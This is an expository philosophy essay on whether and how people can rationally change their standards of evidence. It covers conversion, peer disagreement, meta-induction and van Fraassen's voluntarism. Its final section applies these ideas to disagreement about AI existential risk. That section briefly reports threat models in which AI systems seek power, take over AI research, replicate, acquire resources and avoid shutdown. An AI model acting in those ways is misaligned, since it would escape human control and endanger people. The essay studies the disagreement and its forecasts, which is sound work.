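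Levy, in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, accepts that Taylor's appeal to a universal feature of human life may work for modern science, but doubts that it works elsewhere. He argues that the evidence about transitions is compatible with thorough relativism, and that even a successful argument wouldn't show that people who reject the new view are irrational. This last objection is weak if the old view contained a contradiction, but stronger when people disagree about the purpose of an activity. Taylor himself allows that argument may fail between very different cultures.

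### Disagreeing with one's former self

Another approach is to treat a convert and her former self as two people who disagree. Under the philosopher David Christensen's *Independence* principle, someone deciding how much to trust another person's belief shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind her own belief about the same matter. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates $23 each and the other $26. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from her own, so both should become less confident. In *Religious Disagreement*, De Cruz contrasts this case with one in which a friend says that 2 + 2 = 5, which is a reason to doubt the friend.

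De Cruz's *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement* applies the principle to Catherine, an atheist philosopher who becomes a theist. She and her old friend Miguel both have to decide what to make of the change, since she now believes things she found implausible a year ago. She can't assume that her later self is wiser, because the causes of a conversion may have no bearing on whether the new beliefs are true. Sociologists find that people often convert because they feel some tension in their lives and form attachments to members of the new group. Some young French converts to Islam said they hoped it would make them more disciplined.

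But people usually get their original religious beliefs from their parents, and that has no more to do with the truth than the causes of a conversion do. De Cruz concludes that, unless someone has indoctrinated or coerced the convert, the causes of her new beliefs are typically no worse than the causes of her old ones. Catherine has also learned from experience that her religious beliefs can change, which is a reason to listen to people who disagree with her. De Cruz thinks Catherine and Miguel should discuss her reasons.

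Her model for this discussion is a letter by Augustine. As a young man, he belonged to the Manichaeans, a religious movement that promised reasons for its doctrines and criticised the Church for demanding faith. He persuaded his friend Honoratus to join. After becoming a Christian, he had to explain why Honoratus should trust him this time.

Augustine describes his doubts but doesn't offer his conversion as evidence. He argues that the Manichaeans' objections to the Bible, based on apparent conflicts between the Old and New Testaments, were weaker than he and his friend had thought. He also argues that the Manichaeans fail their own standard, because they can't give reasons for their more obscure doctrines. He recalls that their celebrated teacher Faustus, who was supposed to resolve every difficulty, turned out to be merely eloquent. He thinks nobody could meet the standard, since we all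 rely on testimony even to know who our parents are.

Honoratus could assess all these arguments as a Manichaean, so the letter is a good example of a test that both sides accept. It also shows the limits of such tests, because he could have accepted every argument and left the Manichaeans without joining the Church. De Cruz notes that Augustine doesn't claim to have refuted the Manichaeans' doctrines or established the Church's. De Cruz thinks Augustine could reasonably conclude that his new beliefs rested on better grounds than his old ones, even if he wasn't justified in thinking they were true.

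### Doubts about rationality and doubts about truth

Someone who sets aside her own reasoning can ask separately whether the belief she reached by it is likely to be rational and whether it is likely to be true. Schoenfield argues that only doubts about rationality should make her less confident.

Both doubts arise in one of her examples. You solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a drug in your coffee. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. Suppose you normally get nine in ten right, but only one in 20 after taking the drug. Leaving aside your actual reasoning, your chance of being right is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 47.5%. You should become much less confident, whether your worry is that your belief may be irrational or that it may be false.

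To separate the two explanations, Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, uninfluenced by drugs or a community, and considers whether God exists. He comes to believe in God while recognising that the same evidence also makes disbelief rational. If he sets his reasoning aside, he can be confident that his belief is rational, but he has no grounds for thinking it is true, because he could have reached the opposite conclusion just as rationally. If such doubts required him to give up his belief, nobody could keep a belief after recognising that the evidence also permitted its denial. Schoenfield thinks people can, and so rejects the requirement.

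A defender of uniqueness can reply that the man should give up his belief, and count this against permissivism. So the distinction doesn't settle the dispute, but it does identify some useful tests. Suppose Ruth learns that she began to prefer unification in the week she started taking a medicine that impairs judgement. Her old and new standards both give her reason to suspect that the change was irrational. If she learns only that an equally careful colleague moved in the opposite direction, Schoenfield would let her keep her view, provided both views are reasonable.

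### Track records

Most people with different standards accept that a method deserves some trust if it keeps making accurate predictions. This assumes that past success is a guide to the future, and defending the assumption by saying that it has worked so far would be circular. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, offers a defence that doesn't depend on that assumption.

His proposal, *meta-induction*, is to base one's predictions on those of all the available methods, giving more weight to methods that have done better. The methods can include anything from statistics to crystal gazing. Each prediction is a number from 0 to 1, and it earns a score of 1 minus its error. If *m* methods have each made *n* predictions, and a method's total score so far is *S*, its weight is proportional to

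exp(*ηS*), where *η* = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1)).

For suitable measures of error, including squared error, the average score from following this rule can't fall short of the best method's average by more than 1.77√(ln *m* / *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The theorem holds for every sequence of events, including those in which the future is nothing like the past. It doesn't guarantee good predictions, because all the available methods may be bad. But if a clairvoyant outperformed the scientists, people using meta-induction would end up following the clairvoyant.

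Ruth can apply the rule to the 20 old disputes she looked up, in which backing simplicity was right 14 times and backing unification 17 times. Meta-induction gives these two methods weights of about 18% and 82%. If the unifying theory now merits a credence of 0.1 by her old standards and 0.7 by her new ones, the weighted average is 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.7, or about 0.59. She would have reached the same figure before her switch if she had known the record and trusted the rule.

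With two methods and 20 predictions, however, the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 0.33. The two methods' success rates differ by only 0.15, so the guarantee has no practical use here. Ruth would need about 2,000 disputes to reduce the limit to 0.03.

She would also have to decide what counts as right. If she counted a theory as right once most physicists accepted it, the record might only show that physicists like unification. It would be fairer to score theories on measurements that nobody had made when the dispute began. Weather forecasters have long records of this kind, and people who forecast the progress of AI have shorter ones. Many religious and philosophical claims have no such record. Schurz doesn't exclude religious prophecy in principle, but thinks evidence of its predictive success is missing.

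### How evidence brings people together

New evidence can settle a question between people who have different priors. Suppose one person's credence in a claim is 0.1 and another's is 0.6, so their odds are 1 to 9 and 3 to 2. If both give a finding a likelihood ratio of 10, each multiplies her odds by 10.

| Evidence | Credence starting from 0.1 | Credence starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.60 |
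| Likelihood ratio of 10 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Likelihood ratio of 100 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

If these are one person's credences under her old and new standards, she expects a switch to add 0.25 to her Brier error before the evidence, 0.17 after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, and about 0.006 after evidence with a ratio of 100. By then it hardly matters which standards she uses for this question.

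A fair test can also count against the claim. Suppose the finding has a 90% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 9% chance if it is false. If it doesn't turn up, the likelihood ratio is 10% to 91%, or about 0.11, and the credences fall to 0.01 and 0.14.

All this depends on agreement about the ratio. Suppose that by the old standards the finding is just as probable whether or not the claim is true. The ratio is then 1, so someone who holds those standards stays at 0.1, while someone with the new standards goes from 0.6 to 0.94 or even 0.99, and the same evidence has moved them further apart. This happens when a person who gives no weight to arguments without a track record hears such an argument, and hearing more of them won't change her probability.

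Smaller disagreements matter less. If the person who starts at 0.1 thinks each finding has a likelihood ratio of only 2, seven independent findings together have a ratio of 128 and raise her probability to 0.93. But Schurz points out that for any finite amount of evidence, some prior is biased enough to outweigh it.

Ruth and the colleague who moved in the opposite direction could choose an experiment for which their theories give different predictions and, before either knows the result, write down how probable each theory makes each outcome. This would settle the ratio in advance, and if one of them later called the result irrelevant, that person would have to explain why it had seemed relevant earlier.

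### Where shared tests run out

Common ground can settle a change of standards if the person counts the same things as successes before and after, and if enough of those successes or failures become known. The landowner's change meets these conditions, because he always cared about the harvest. Ruth's may meet them one day. For now, both theories fit every measurement, so the most she and her earlier self can agree on is that someone should do the experiment. That is good advice, but it doesn't tell her how confident to be while she waits, or whether to spend the next ten years on the unifying theory.

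Paul's sceptic and believer share fewer tests. Blanchard and Paul, in *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, contrast religious disputes with a disagreement about where the nearest coffee shop is, where both people know how to find out. Religious traditions often have their own sources of knowledge, such as a scripture, a teacher or a special faculty for perceiving God. The believer may think that a feeling of God's presence is ten times more likely if God exists, while the sceptic thinks people would have such feelings anyway. They can discuss whether the feelings depend on upbringing or expectation, and each might learn something. But if the believer holds that only people with the right attitude can perceive God, both expect the sceptic to perceive nothing, so that result doesn't help them decide who is right.

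Shared tests can also be too weak to decide between two sets of standards, because work done under either set may pass. Corfield imagines a Chinese mathematician in 1600 who has mastered the classical Chinese texts and then learns Euclid's geometry from Jesuit missionaries. A modern mathematician could translate both into set theory and check that the proofs and calculations are correct. That check wouldn't tell the Chinese mathematician which kind of mathematics was more worth doing.

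MacIntyre gives an example in which the two sides lack even a neutral description of what they disagree about. In Ireland around 1700, the native Irish called one place Doire Colmcille, after the oak grove of St Columba, and English settlers called it Londonderry. Using the English name meant accepting the settlement as legitimate. The settlers thought they were acquiring unowned land, but the Irish thought the settlers were seizing land that nobody could ever own privately. Someone who had lived in both communities could understand both views but would have no third set of standards, acceptable to both communities, for choosing between them.

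## The view that the switch is a choice no standard can certify

If no shared test decides between two sets of standards, a person may have to choose. Van Fraassen thinks this happens in the deepest changes of mind. In his view, people can be rational in making such a change even though none of the standards available to them beforehand requires it.

### What voluntarism permits

Van Fraassen holds that whatever reason permits is rational, a view he calls *voluntarism*, and he describes rationality as "bridled irrationality". Kusch says in *Stances, Voluntarism, Relativism* that the bridle consists mainly of logic, the laws of probability and the principle that people should take suitable means to their ends. In *Reply to Chakravartty, Jauernig, and McMullin*, van Fraassen (2004) says that the one definitive mark of irrationality is to sabotage oneself by one's own lights, as a juror does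 who wants a true verdict but sleeps through the testimony. But two jurors can differ in how they weigh finding the truth against avoiding error without sabotaging themselves, because neither logic nor probability theory fixes the weights.

People also differ in what van Fraassen calls *stances*, which are clusters of values, commitments and policies, with some beliefs, that guide a person's inquiries. His main example is empiricism, which many philosophers define as the belief that experience is our only source of information. Kusch explains why van Fraassen rejects that definition. Empiricists admire the way scientists give every hypothesis a fair hearing. If their central belief were a hypothesis, they would owe its denial a fair hearing too, and couldn't use the belief to dismiss their opponents at the outset. Van Fraassen thinks empiricists are instead united by an admiration for science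 and an impatience with certain kinds of explanation.

A policy can't license its own replacement. Suppose someone's policy is to give no weight to arguments of a kind with no track record, and a friend offers her a philosophical argument for dropping that policy. If arguments like the friend's have no track record, her policy requires her to ignore it. She could have adopted a more flexible policy, with a clause stating when to abandon it, but then she would be following the policy when she abandoned it. To replace the whole policy, including that clause, she has to break her commitment to it. Van Fraassen thinks she may break it, since people who know they are fallible shouldn't treat any such commitment as irrevocable.

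One might advise her to choose whichever policy is most likely to prove right, judging by her present opinions. Van Fraassen objects that this advice rules out giving up any of those opinions, and that if she is keeping them, it amounts to telling her to be rational. Defenders of the old standards would accept the first point but not see it as a problem. To answer them, he needs examples of people who rationally made a change that their earlier opinions could not support. McMullin's account of Galileo suggests that such examples are harder to find than van Fraassen supposes.

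### Decision theory and emotion

Ordinary decision theory can't tell Ruth whether to spend ten years on the unifying theory until she has decided which credence in it to use, and her two sets of standards disagree about that. Suppose that, on some scale, the work is worth 10 if the theory is true and nothing if it is false, and that we subtract 2 in either case for the ten years it takes. With a credence of 0.1, the project has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so she should decline, but with a credence of 0.7 the expected value is 5, so she should start at once.

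The values may also be in dispute. Someone who has come to care about unification might think success would be worth 30. The project would then have an expected value of 1 even at a credence of 0.1. Van Fraassen sees this difficulty in applying decision theory to revolutions.

Van Fraassen concludes that something other than deliberation must change the probabilities and values, and he turns to Jean-Paul Sartre's account of emotion. Sartre thought that emotions transform how a situation appears to someone who can't deal with it as it stands. In one example, a man who can't reach a bunch of grapes comes to see them as too green to eat. Van Fraassen counts as an emotion whatever plays this role in a decision by changing what seems likely or worth having, even if the person feels nothing in particular.

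McMullin asks why a change of values has to involve emotion, when scientists can rationally judge that an old theory is no longer worth defending. Van Fraassen agrees that the judgement is rational. But he thinks that scientists immersed in the old theory can't see any advantages in its rival, so they first have to become less committed to the old theory, and nothing they believed or valued beforehand can justify that step.

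Van Fraassen's favourite example outside science is the father in Franz Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, whose son Gregor has turned into a giant insect. The father can't reason his way from thinking that the creature is his sick son to thinking that it isn't his son. His daughter's despair and his own anger change his mind, and van Fraassen thinks that we endorse his decision in retrospect. The example is strange because Kafka tells most of the story from Gregor's point of view, and the reader knows that Gregor still understands his family and worries about them. If the creature is still Gregor, the father's anger has stopped him from recognising his own son.

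Sartre's example of the grapes also supports Kindi's complaint that an emotion can cause a change without being a reason for it, since the grapes are no greener than before.

### Being moved by a description one thinks false

Ward Jones tries to fill this gap in *Being Moved by a Way the World is Not*. His example is "A Canticle to the Waterbirds" by the American poet William Everson, which describes the birds of the Pacific Northwest as praising God in places no human can reach. Jones is an atheist who knows such birds well. He thinks the description is false, but it moves him deeply.

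Jones begins by observing that emotions reveal how people evaluate things, as a man's grief for a pet shows how much he valued it. Everson's poem describes the real world, and it moves Jones by describing it. Jones argues that he is therefore approving, in part, of the description. Since he doesn't think the description is true, he must think it meets some other standard for good descriptions, though he leaves open which one. He concludes that he has a reason to take Everson's view seriously, but he doesn't conclude that he has a reason to believe it. He thinks he should be less dismissive of religious believers, and that it would be reasonable for him to explore their view further.

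Jones denies that he is moved because he would like there to be a God. He says he has no such wish, and that people can be moved by descriptions of a world they would hate to live in, such as Hamlet's speeches about the pointlessness of life. He may merely find the poem beautiful. Jones accepts that he hasn't shown that beautiful descriptions tend to be true, and that pursuing the view on this basis would be irresponsible if there could be no connection between beauty and truth.

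He also needs to separate the description from its wording. If a plain paragraph saying that God made the birds and that they praise him didn't appeal to Jones, he might be approving mostly of Everson's language. This is less of a problem in science, where people can express the same theory in several ways.

Johannes Kepler is a good example of what Jones has in mind. As a young man, Kepler was enchanted by the idea that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, explained the spacing of the six known planets. The idea was wrong, but his wish to confirm it helped bring him to Tycho Brahe, whose observations he later used to discover that planets move in ellipses. Kepler's enthusiasm was a fair reason to investigate the idea, but it would have been a poor reason to keep believing it when the measurements didn't fit.

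Jones thinks that a scientist in this position couldn't explain her reason in a journal article. She could only predict that colleagues with the right background would respond as she did if they worked through the theory themselves. Other people could check this prediction, but if it came true, that may only mean that the colleagues' training gave them the same tastes.

### Choosing what kind of inquirer to be

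Jones explains how someone might start to move towards a new view, whereas Callahan's *epistemic existentialism* is about why a person may keep her current standards. Callahan, a standards permissivist, holds that people have their standards, or "frameworks", partly because of choices about who to be, including which values and methods to use in forming opinions.

This gives her an answer to the charge that loyalty to one's own standards is arbitrary. If a scientist had chosen Nadia's standards by tossing a coin, they would just be the ones Nadia happened to have. But suppose Nadia once accused a friend of theft on thin evidence, was ashamed of it, and has spent years training herself to be careful. Her caution is then hers in a deeper sense. She can stay cautious without finding fault in a bolder juror, just as a cellist can practise without first proving that the cello is better than the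 violin.

The comparison leaves out that Nadia's question has a correct answer, since the defendant in her trial either committed the crime or didn't, while a cellist isn't trying to get anything right by preferring the cello. The history of Nadia's caution explains why she identifies with it, but a person could work just as hard at becoming credulous. If earlier standards she got from her parents guided her choices, her framework still depends on an accident of birth. If nothing guided them, they look rather like coin tosses. An existentialist can reply that Nadia is responsible for her choices, as she would not be for a coin toss. That seems true, but responsibility for a belief doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

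An appeal to identity also covers only large changes, such as giving up one's religious beliefs, as Dandelet objects. If a pill would lower Nadia's threshold for believing things about bus timetables from 90% to 89%, taking it would hardly betray who she is.

Callahan could perhaps answer by appealing to commitment instead of identity. Someone who has resolved never to lie breaks her resolution by telling one small lie, even though she doesn't become a different person. Nadia would likewise break a commitment by taking the pill, however little it mattered. And a person who adopted new standards every morning would have no real commitments to break, so she could hardly claim to have chosen a framework. But people can release themselves from their resolutions. If Nadia sincerely decided tonight to be a bolder inquirer from now on, Callahan's view would seem to allow it, provided the new standards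 were reasonable. The view would still give her no reason to think she was now more likely to reach true verdicts.

### The charge of relativism

If several stances are rational and people choose between them according to their values, it can seem that nobody can call anyone else's stance wrong. Chakravartty (2004), in *Stance relativism*, argues that voluntarism does lead to a form of relativism. Empiricists complain that metaphysicians try to explain things that need no explanation, but metaphysicians think those things do need one. Each side relies on a policy the other rejects, so neither has given the other a reason to change.

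Chakravartty says that a sophisticated relativist would try to show that her opponent's position fails by his own standards. But van Fraassen holds that metaphysics is a rational stance, which means that it doesn't fail by the metaphysician's own standards. So van Fraassen must give up either his attack on metaphysics or his claim that it is rationally permissible.

Chakravartty also thinks many people will find van Fraassen's conception of rationality too thin. A *counter-inductivist* expects the future to be unlike the past, so each sunrise makes her more confident that the sun won't rise tomorrow. If her beliefs are consistent and her probabilities obey the usual laws, van Fraassen's rules seem to permit her views. Chakravartty suggests adding to these rules the forms of inductive reasoning that both sides already use and that people need to form acceptable beliefs. He notes that this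 may be circular, since "acceptable" presumably means something like "rational".

Van Fraassen replies that a person doesn't give up her own values by admitting that other people have different ones. Many Greeks and Romans saw nothing wrong with slavery. When we say that people have since gained moral insight, we rely on our own values, but we can't describe what we think happened without relying on them. Nobody would infer from this that opposition to slavery is just a matter of taste. In an earlier paper, *From vicious circle to infinite regress and back again*, he had warned of a "debilitating relativism" once philosophers stopped believing in secure foundations for knowledge. He now says that if his view is a kind of relativism, it isn't the debilitating kind.

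He adds that real opponents have more in common than imaginary ones. The metaphysicians he criticises agree with him that philosophers should make statements with real content, admit when they are relying on personal preferences, and use methods that suit their goals. He can therefore argue that they fall short of standards they accept. But if they do fail by their own standards, they come close to sabotaging themselves, which is what he counts as irrational. To avoid Chakravartty's dilemma, he would have to say that metaphysics is a permissible stance that its present supporters follow badly.

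Kusch accepts the word "relativism" and thinks it does no harm here. On his reading of voluntarism, judgements are justified only relative to some stance, and there is no neutral position from which to rank stances. This doesn't make all stances equally good, since calling them equal would also rank them. He thinks two people with different stances can still argue. One can show the other that one of her beliefs or values fits badly with something they both accept, or with her other commitments, though this may not change her mind.

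The philosopher Paul Boghossian finds relativism unstable. If someone thinks that a rival's standards are in some sense as valid as her own, he asks, why does she prefer hers? Kusch answers that she can see how the rival's beliefs follow from a reasonable weighting of values but weighs those values differently herself, which gives her a reason not to convert. This resembles the permissivist's defence of loyalty, so Dandelet's question about what kind of attitude people take to their own standards applies here too. Kusch also points out that people in a revolution are in a different situation, because they have lost confidence in the old view and still find the new one absurd. His answer explains why a person may calmly keep her standards, but it doesn't help someone in a crisis decide whether to change them.

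A voluntarist can also be more permissive than van Fraassen. Graham Priest, a logician who thinks that some contradictions are true, treats consistency as one merit of a theory that others, such as simplicity, can outweigh. Kusch calls a voluntarism that accepts this *radical*, and van Fraassen's own version *moderate*. Van Fraassen isn't convinced that consistency is just one merit among others, because if every sentence followed from every other, there would be no distinctions left, and nobody could state even a relativist position. Kusch replies that consistency can be very important and still occasionally be outweighed. But the radical version gives someone whose beliefs turn out to conflict one more way to defend them.

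Chakravartty has since become more sympathetic to voluntarism, but does not claim to have removed the difficulty. Chakravartty (2011), in *A puzzle about voluntarism about rational epistemic stances*, says that scientific work pushes people towards agreement on a stance, while nothing comparable does so in philosophy. This leaves what he calls an apparently irresolvable mystery about the grounds on which anyone chooses a basic stance. Chakravartty (2019) thinks some disputes about what exists cannot be resolved, and considers this part of the human condition. Bhakthavatsalam, in *Revisiting Stance Voluntarism*, objects that a person who appeals to her own values can justify her stance only to people who already share it, and looks for a pragmatic justification that others could accept.

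### Standards chosen for comfort

Tom's wife has died. He has always thought that mediums' messages are worthless as evidence, and his credence that she still exists in some form is 0.1. If he came to think that a comforting message was six times more likely if she still existed than if she didn't, two independent messages would raise his credence to 0.8. Suppose he adopts this standard because he realises that trusting mediums would make him happier.

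Tom's new beliefs may be consistent, so logic and probability theory don't rule them out. The rule against self-sabotage does count against his switch if he wants to know whether his wife still exists. Trusting mediums would comfort him just as much if she didn't, so he is choosing his standards by a method unrelated to the answer. But if he cares more about comfort than about truth, the switch is an effective means to his end. The rule then allows it, because it only forbids him to defeat his own purposes, whatever they are.

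Van Fraassen has another requirement that seems to apply. He says that nobody can rationally adopt a policy while thinking it much less likely to prove right than an available alternative. Tom currently thinks this about trusting mediums, so he can't rationally adopt that policy unless his opinion changes. But on van Fraassen's account, emotions change what seems probable. If grief makes mediums seem trustworthy to Tom, he no longer violates the requirement. Van Fraassen introduced emotion to explain how a physicist could come to accept a theory that had seemed absurd, but the same explanation also covers how Tom could come to trust mediums.

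Jones's account is stricter. It would give Tom at most a reason to take mediums seriously, and perhaps not even that, because Jones answered the suspicion of wishful thinking partly by saying that he had no wish for God to exist. Tom badly wants his wife to exist, so he can't give the same answer. Callahan's view might also support a criticism of Tom. If people are responsible for the inquirers they become, he can't excuse himself by saying that the evidence forced him to believe. But if he openly chooses to be someone who puts consolation first, her view can't rule out his standards without a separate account of which standards are reasonable.

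Some philosophers think that considerations unrelated to truth can affect what it is rational to believe. In a familiar example, someone may need more evidence before believing that a sandwich contains no peanuts if her guest has a serious allergy. Wu combines this idea with permissivism in *A Defense of Impurist Permissivism*. But it doesn't obviously help Tom, who wants his comfort to count in favour of a conclusion. In the allergy case, more evidence is needed because a mistake would be more dangerous.

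Tom also faces a practical obstacle. If he remembers that he trusts mediums only because it comforts him, he has reason to doubt each message, and the comfort may not last. If he forgets, or persuades himself that he discovered that they are reliable, he will feel better but will have deceived himself. A voluntarist can object to self-deception and say that she values truth more than comfort and thinks Tom should too. As with slavery, she can say this firmly without first proving it to him. But if Tom is honest about his priorities and somehow keeps his new beliefs, she can't say that he is irrational. People who think he is obviously irrational will see this as a reason to reject voluntarism.

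### Choosing what to investigate and choosing what to believe

Much of voluntarism's appeal concerns what people decide to work on. Jones separates several stages in a conversion, including taking a view seriously, exploring it, working with it, accepting it and believing it. The early stages are largely actions, which people can reasonably choose for reasons that aren't evidence. Ruth could spend ten years on the unifying theory because she finds it exciting, because few other physicists are studying it, or because success would matter so much to her. At a value of 30, the project was worthwhile even with her credence at 0.1, so she could start it without changing her mind about whether the theory was true.

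Two incompatible theories can also both deserve investigation. A physics department could sensibly put one group on the simple theory and another on the unifying one, but nobody could sensibly believe both. And a scientist can learn to reason within a theory without believing it. In *Stance, feeling and phenomenology*, Ratcliffe (2011) makes a similar point about stances. He thinks feelings contribute to philosophical conviction, but he also thinks that when van Fraassen describes what it is like to be an empiricist, he is examining his commitment to empiricism without relying on it.

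For Tom, this makes comfort much less of a problem. His grief is a good reason to find out whether mediums can do what they say. Suppose he and his wife had agreed on a secret word before she died and told nobody. If a medium produced it, that would be evidence even by his old standards, and if 20 mediums failed, he would have learned something too. His hopes would affect which question he asked, but not the likelihood ratio.

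Choosing to explore a theory and choosing to believe it aren't always easy to separate. As Paul's sceptic fears, some investigations change the investigator's standards, so a decision to explore may in practice be a decision to risk believing. Giving a probability to a theory one can't yet understand is also hard. Jones's account is useful in that case, because an emotional response may be one of the few things a person has to go on when deciding what to explore.

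Van Fraassen means his view to cover belief as well as investigation, and it is hardest to accept for belief. If Ruth's ten years of work produced strong enough measurements, she would reach a credence of 0.7 by the standards she started with, and would have no further choice to make. If the work produced nothing, her credence might still rise to 0.7 because she had given so much of her life to the theory. Voluntarism would permit that change as long as her beliefs, goals and values still fitted together, but her colleagues would have good reason to doubt her judgement.

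## A change of standards about AI risk

Ruth can hope that an experiment will one day decide between her two theories. Someone who wonders whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century can't wait for a decisive result, because she wants to know before one happens. She has to judge from forecasts, laboratory tests, historical comparisons and arguments, which people with different standards weigh very differently.

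### Two ways of weighing the evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", but they reject treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but still expect "the speed of human and organizational change" to limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities does.

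A person who thinks this way can take her prior from the record of past technologies, none of which has ended civilisation. She may also have an evidential norm of discounting untested arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a sceptical forecaster, under the alias Blake, who puts this norm bluntly: "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory".

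The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more weight to arguments about how a harm would come about, even if nobody has seen it yet. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say the scenario draws on "trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback", experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes, so they care about track records too. But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called for AI companies to pause or slow down, because they think companies are "not on track to align" an AI that could replace their researchers. (To align an AI is to make it pursue the goals people intend.) They want companies to act on this reasoning before a catastrophe confirms it.

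The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out an argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He assigned probabilities to six premises, including that people will be able to build highly capable AI agents and that some of these agents will seek power in ways nobody intended. He multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

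Sceptics often object that such arguments need many things to go wrong. A concerned participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, under the alias Teshi, replied that one can also list the things that must go right. Suppose four independent steps each have a probability of 50%. If a catastrophe requires all four, its probability is about 6%. If survival requires all four, the probability of catastrophe is about 94%. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is about which outcome to treat as the default.

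### An illustration

The figures in this example are invented. Irene, a civil servant, is considering whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She starts with a prior of 1%, based on the history of technology. She reads the arguments that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. She thinks people would probably produce persuasive arguments like these even if the danger weren't real, so she gives them a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Her odds go from 1:99 to 1.5:99, and her credence rises to about 1.5%.

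Later, Irene comes to think of AI as more like a new species than a new tool, and her prior becomes 10%. She also comes to think that the arguments are six times more likely to look this strong if the danger is real. Her odds go from 1:9 to 6:9, and her credence is now 40%. She could have made either change without the other:

| | Likelihood ratio of 1.5 | Likelihood ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 1% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
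| Prior of 10% | 14% | 40% |

The whole switch multiplies Irene's odds by 44, with a factor of 11 from the change of prior and a factor of 4 from the change of norm. If a friend had convinced her only that she was too dismissive of theoretical arguments, her probability should have risen only to 5.7%.

She also needs to check that she hasn't counted the same arguments twice. If she raised her prior to 10% because the arguments impressed her, she shouldn't then multiply her odds by six because of them.

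### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why real people disagree this much. In a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave much higher probabilities of human extinction from AI than *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the groups hadn't engaged enough with each other's arguments.

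In April and May 2023, the institute therefore brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and reported the results in 2024. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, whose views they had to summarise. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

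They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

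Even this slight convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the large gap isn't surprising, but it is striking that the gap barely narrowed. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the reason, because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

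Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the gap either. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and might change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake and Yael, a concerned participant, were a typical pair. Their estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and they could expect the answer to narrow the gap to about 21.5 points.

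Participants' answers about this crux also reveal something about their evidential norms. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten. Yael's would rise from 22.9% to 30.5%, a ratio of only 1.5. Many sceptics would therefore give a demonstration more weight than Yael would, partly because she already thought a demonstration fairly likely. Blake was an exception, whose estimate would rise only from 0.20% to 0.22%.

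When participants explained their disagreement, they often turned to questions that weren't about AI. Sceptics said that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments are a poor guide to it. Concerned participants replied that AI would change the world too much for ordinary base rates to help. Yet they also argued from precedent, saying that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was more extraordinary, that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living alongside something smarter than themselves.

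The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed about whose opinions counted as evidence. The most informative question for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. One of the most informative questions for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, but the answer would have made no difference to the median sceptic.

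These results depend on people knowing how they would respond to evidence, and there are signs that they didn't. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention. The group also imagined two incidents in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, they treated the incidents as a strong sign of danger, but after about an hour, the median participant thought the incidents would make an existential catastrophe less likely. The participants may have been partly making up their conditional probabilities as they went along.

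### Forecasts since then

Forecasters have since had a lot of new evidence. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so.

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey on when AI would outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a reasonable cost. Both groups thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that this had happened. Assuming it did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the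 median superforecaster in 2047.

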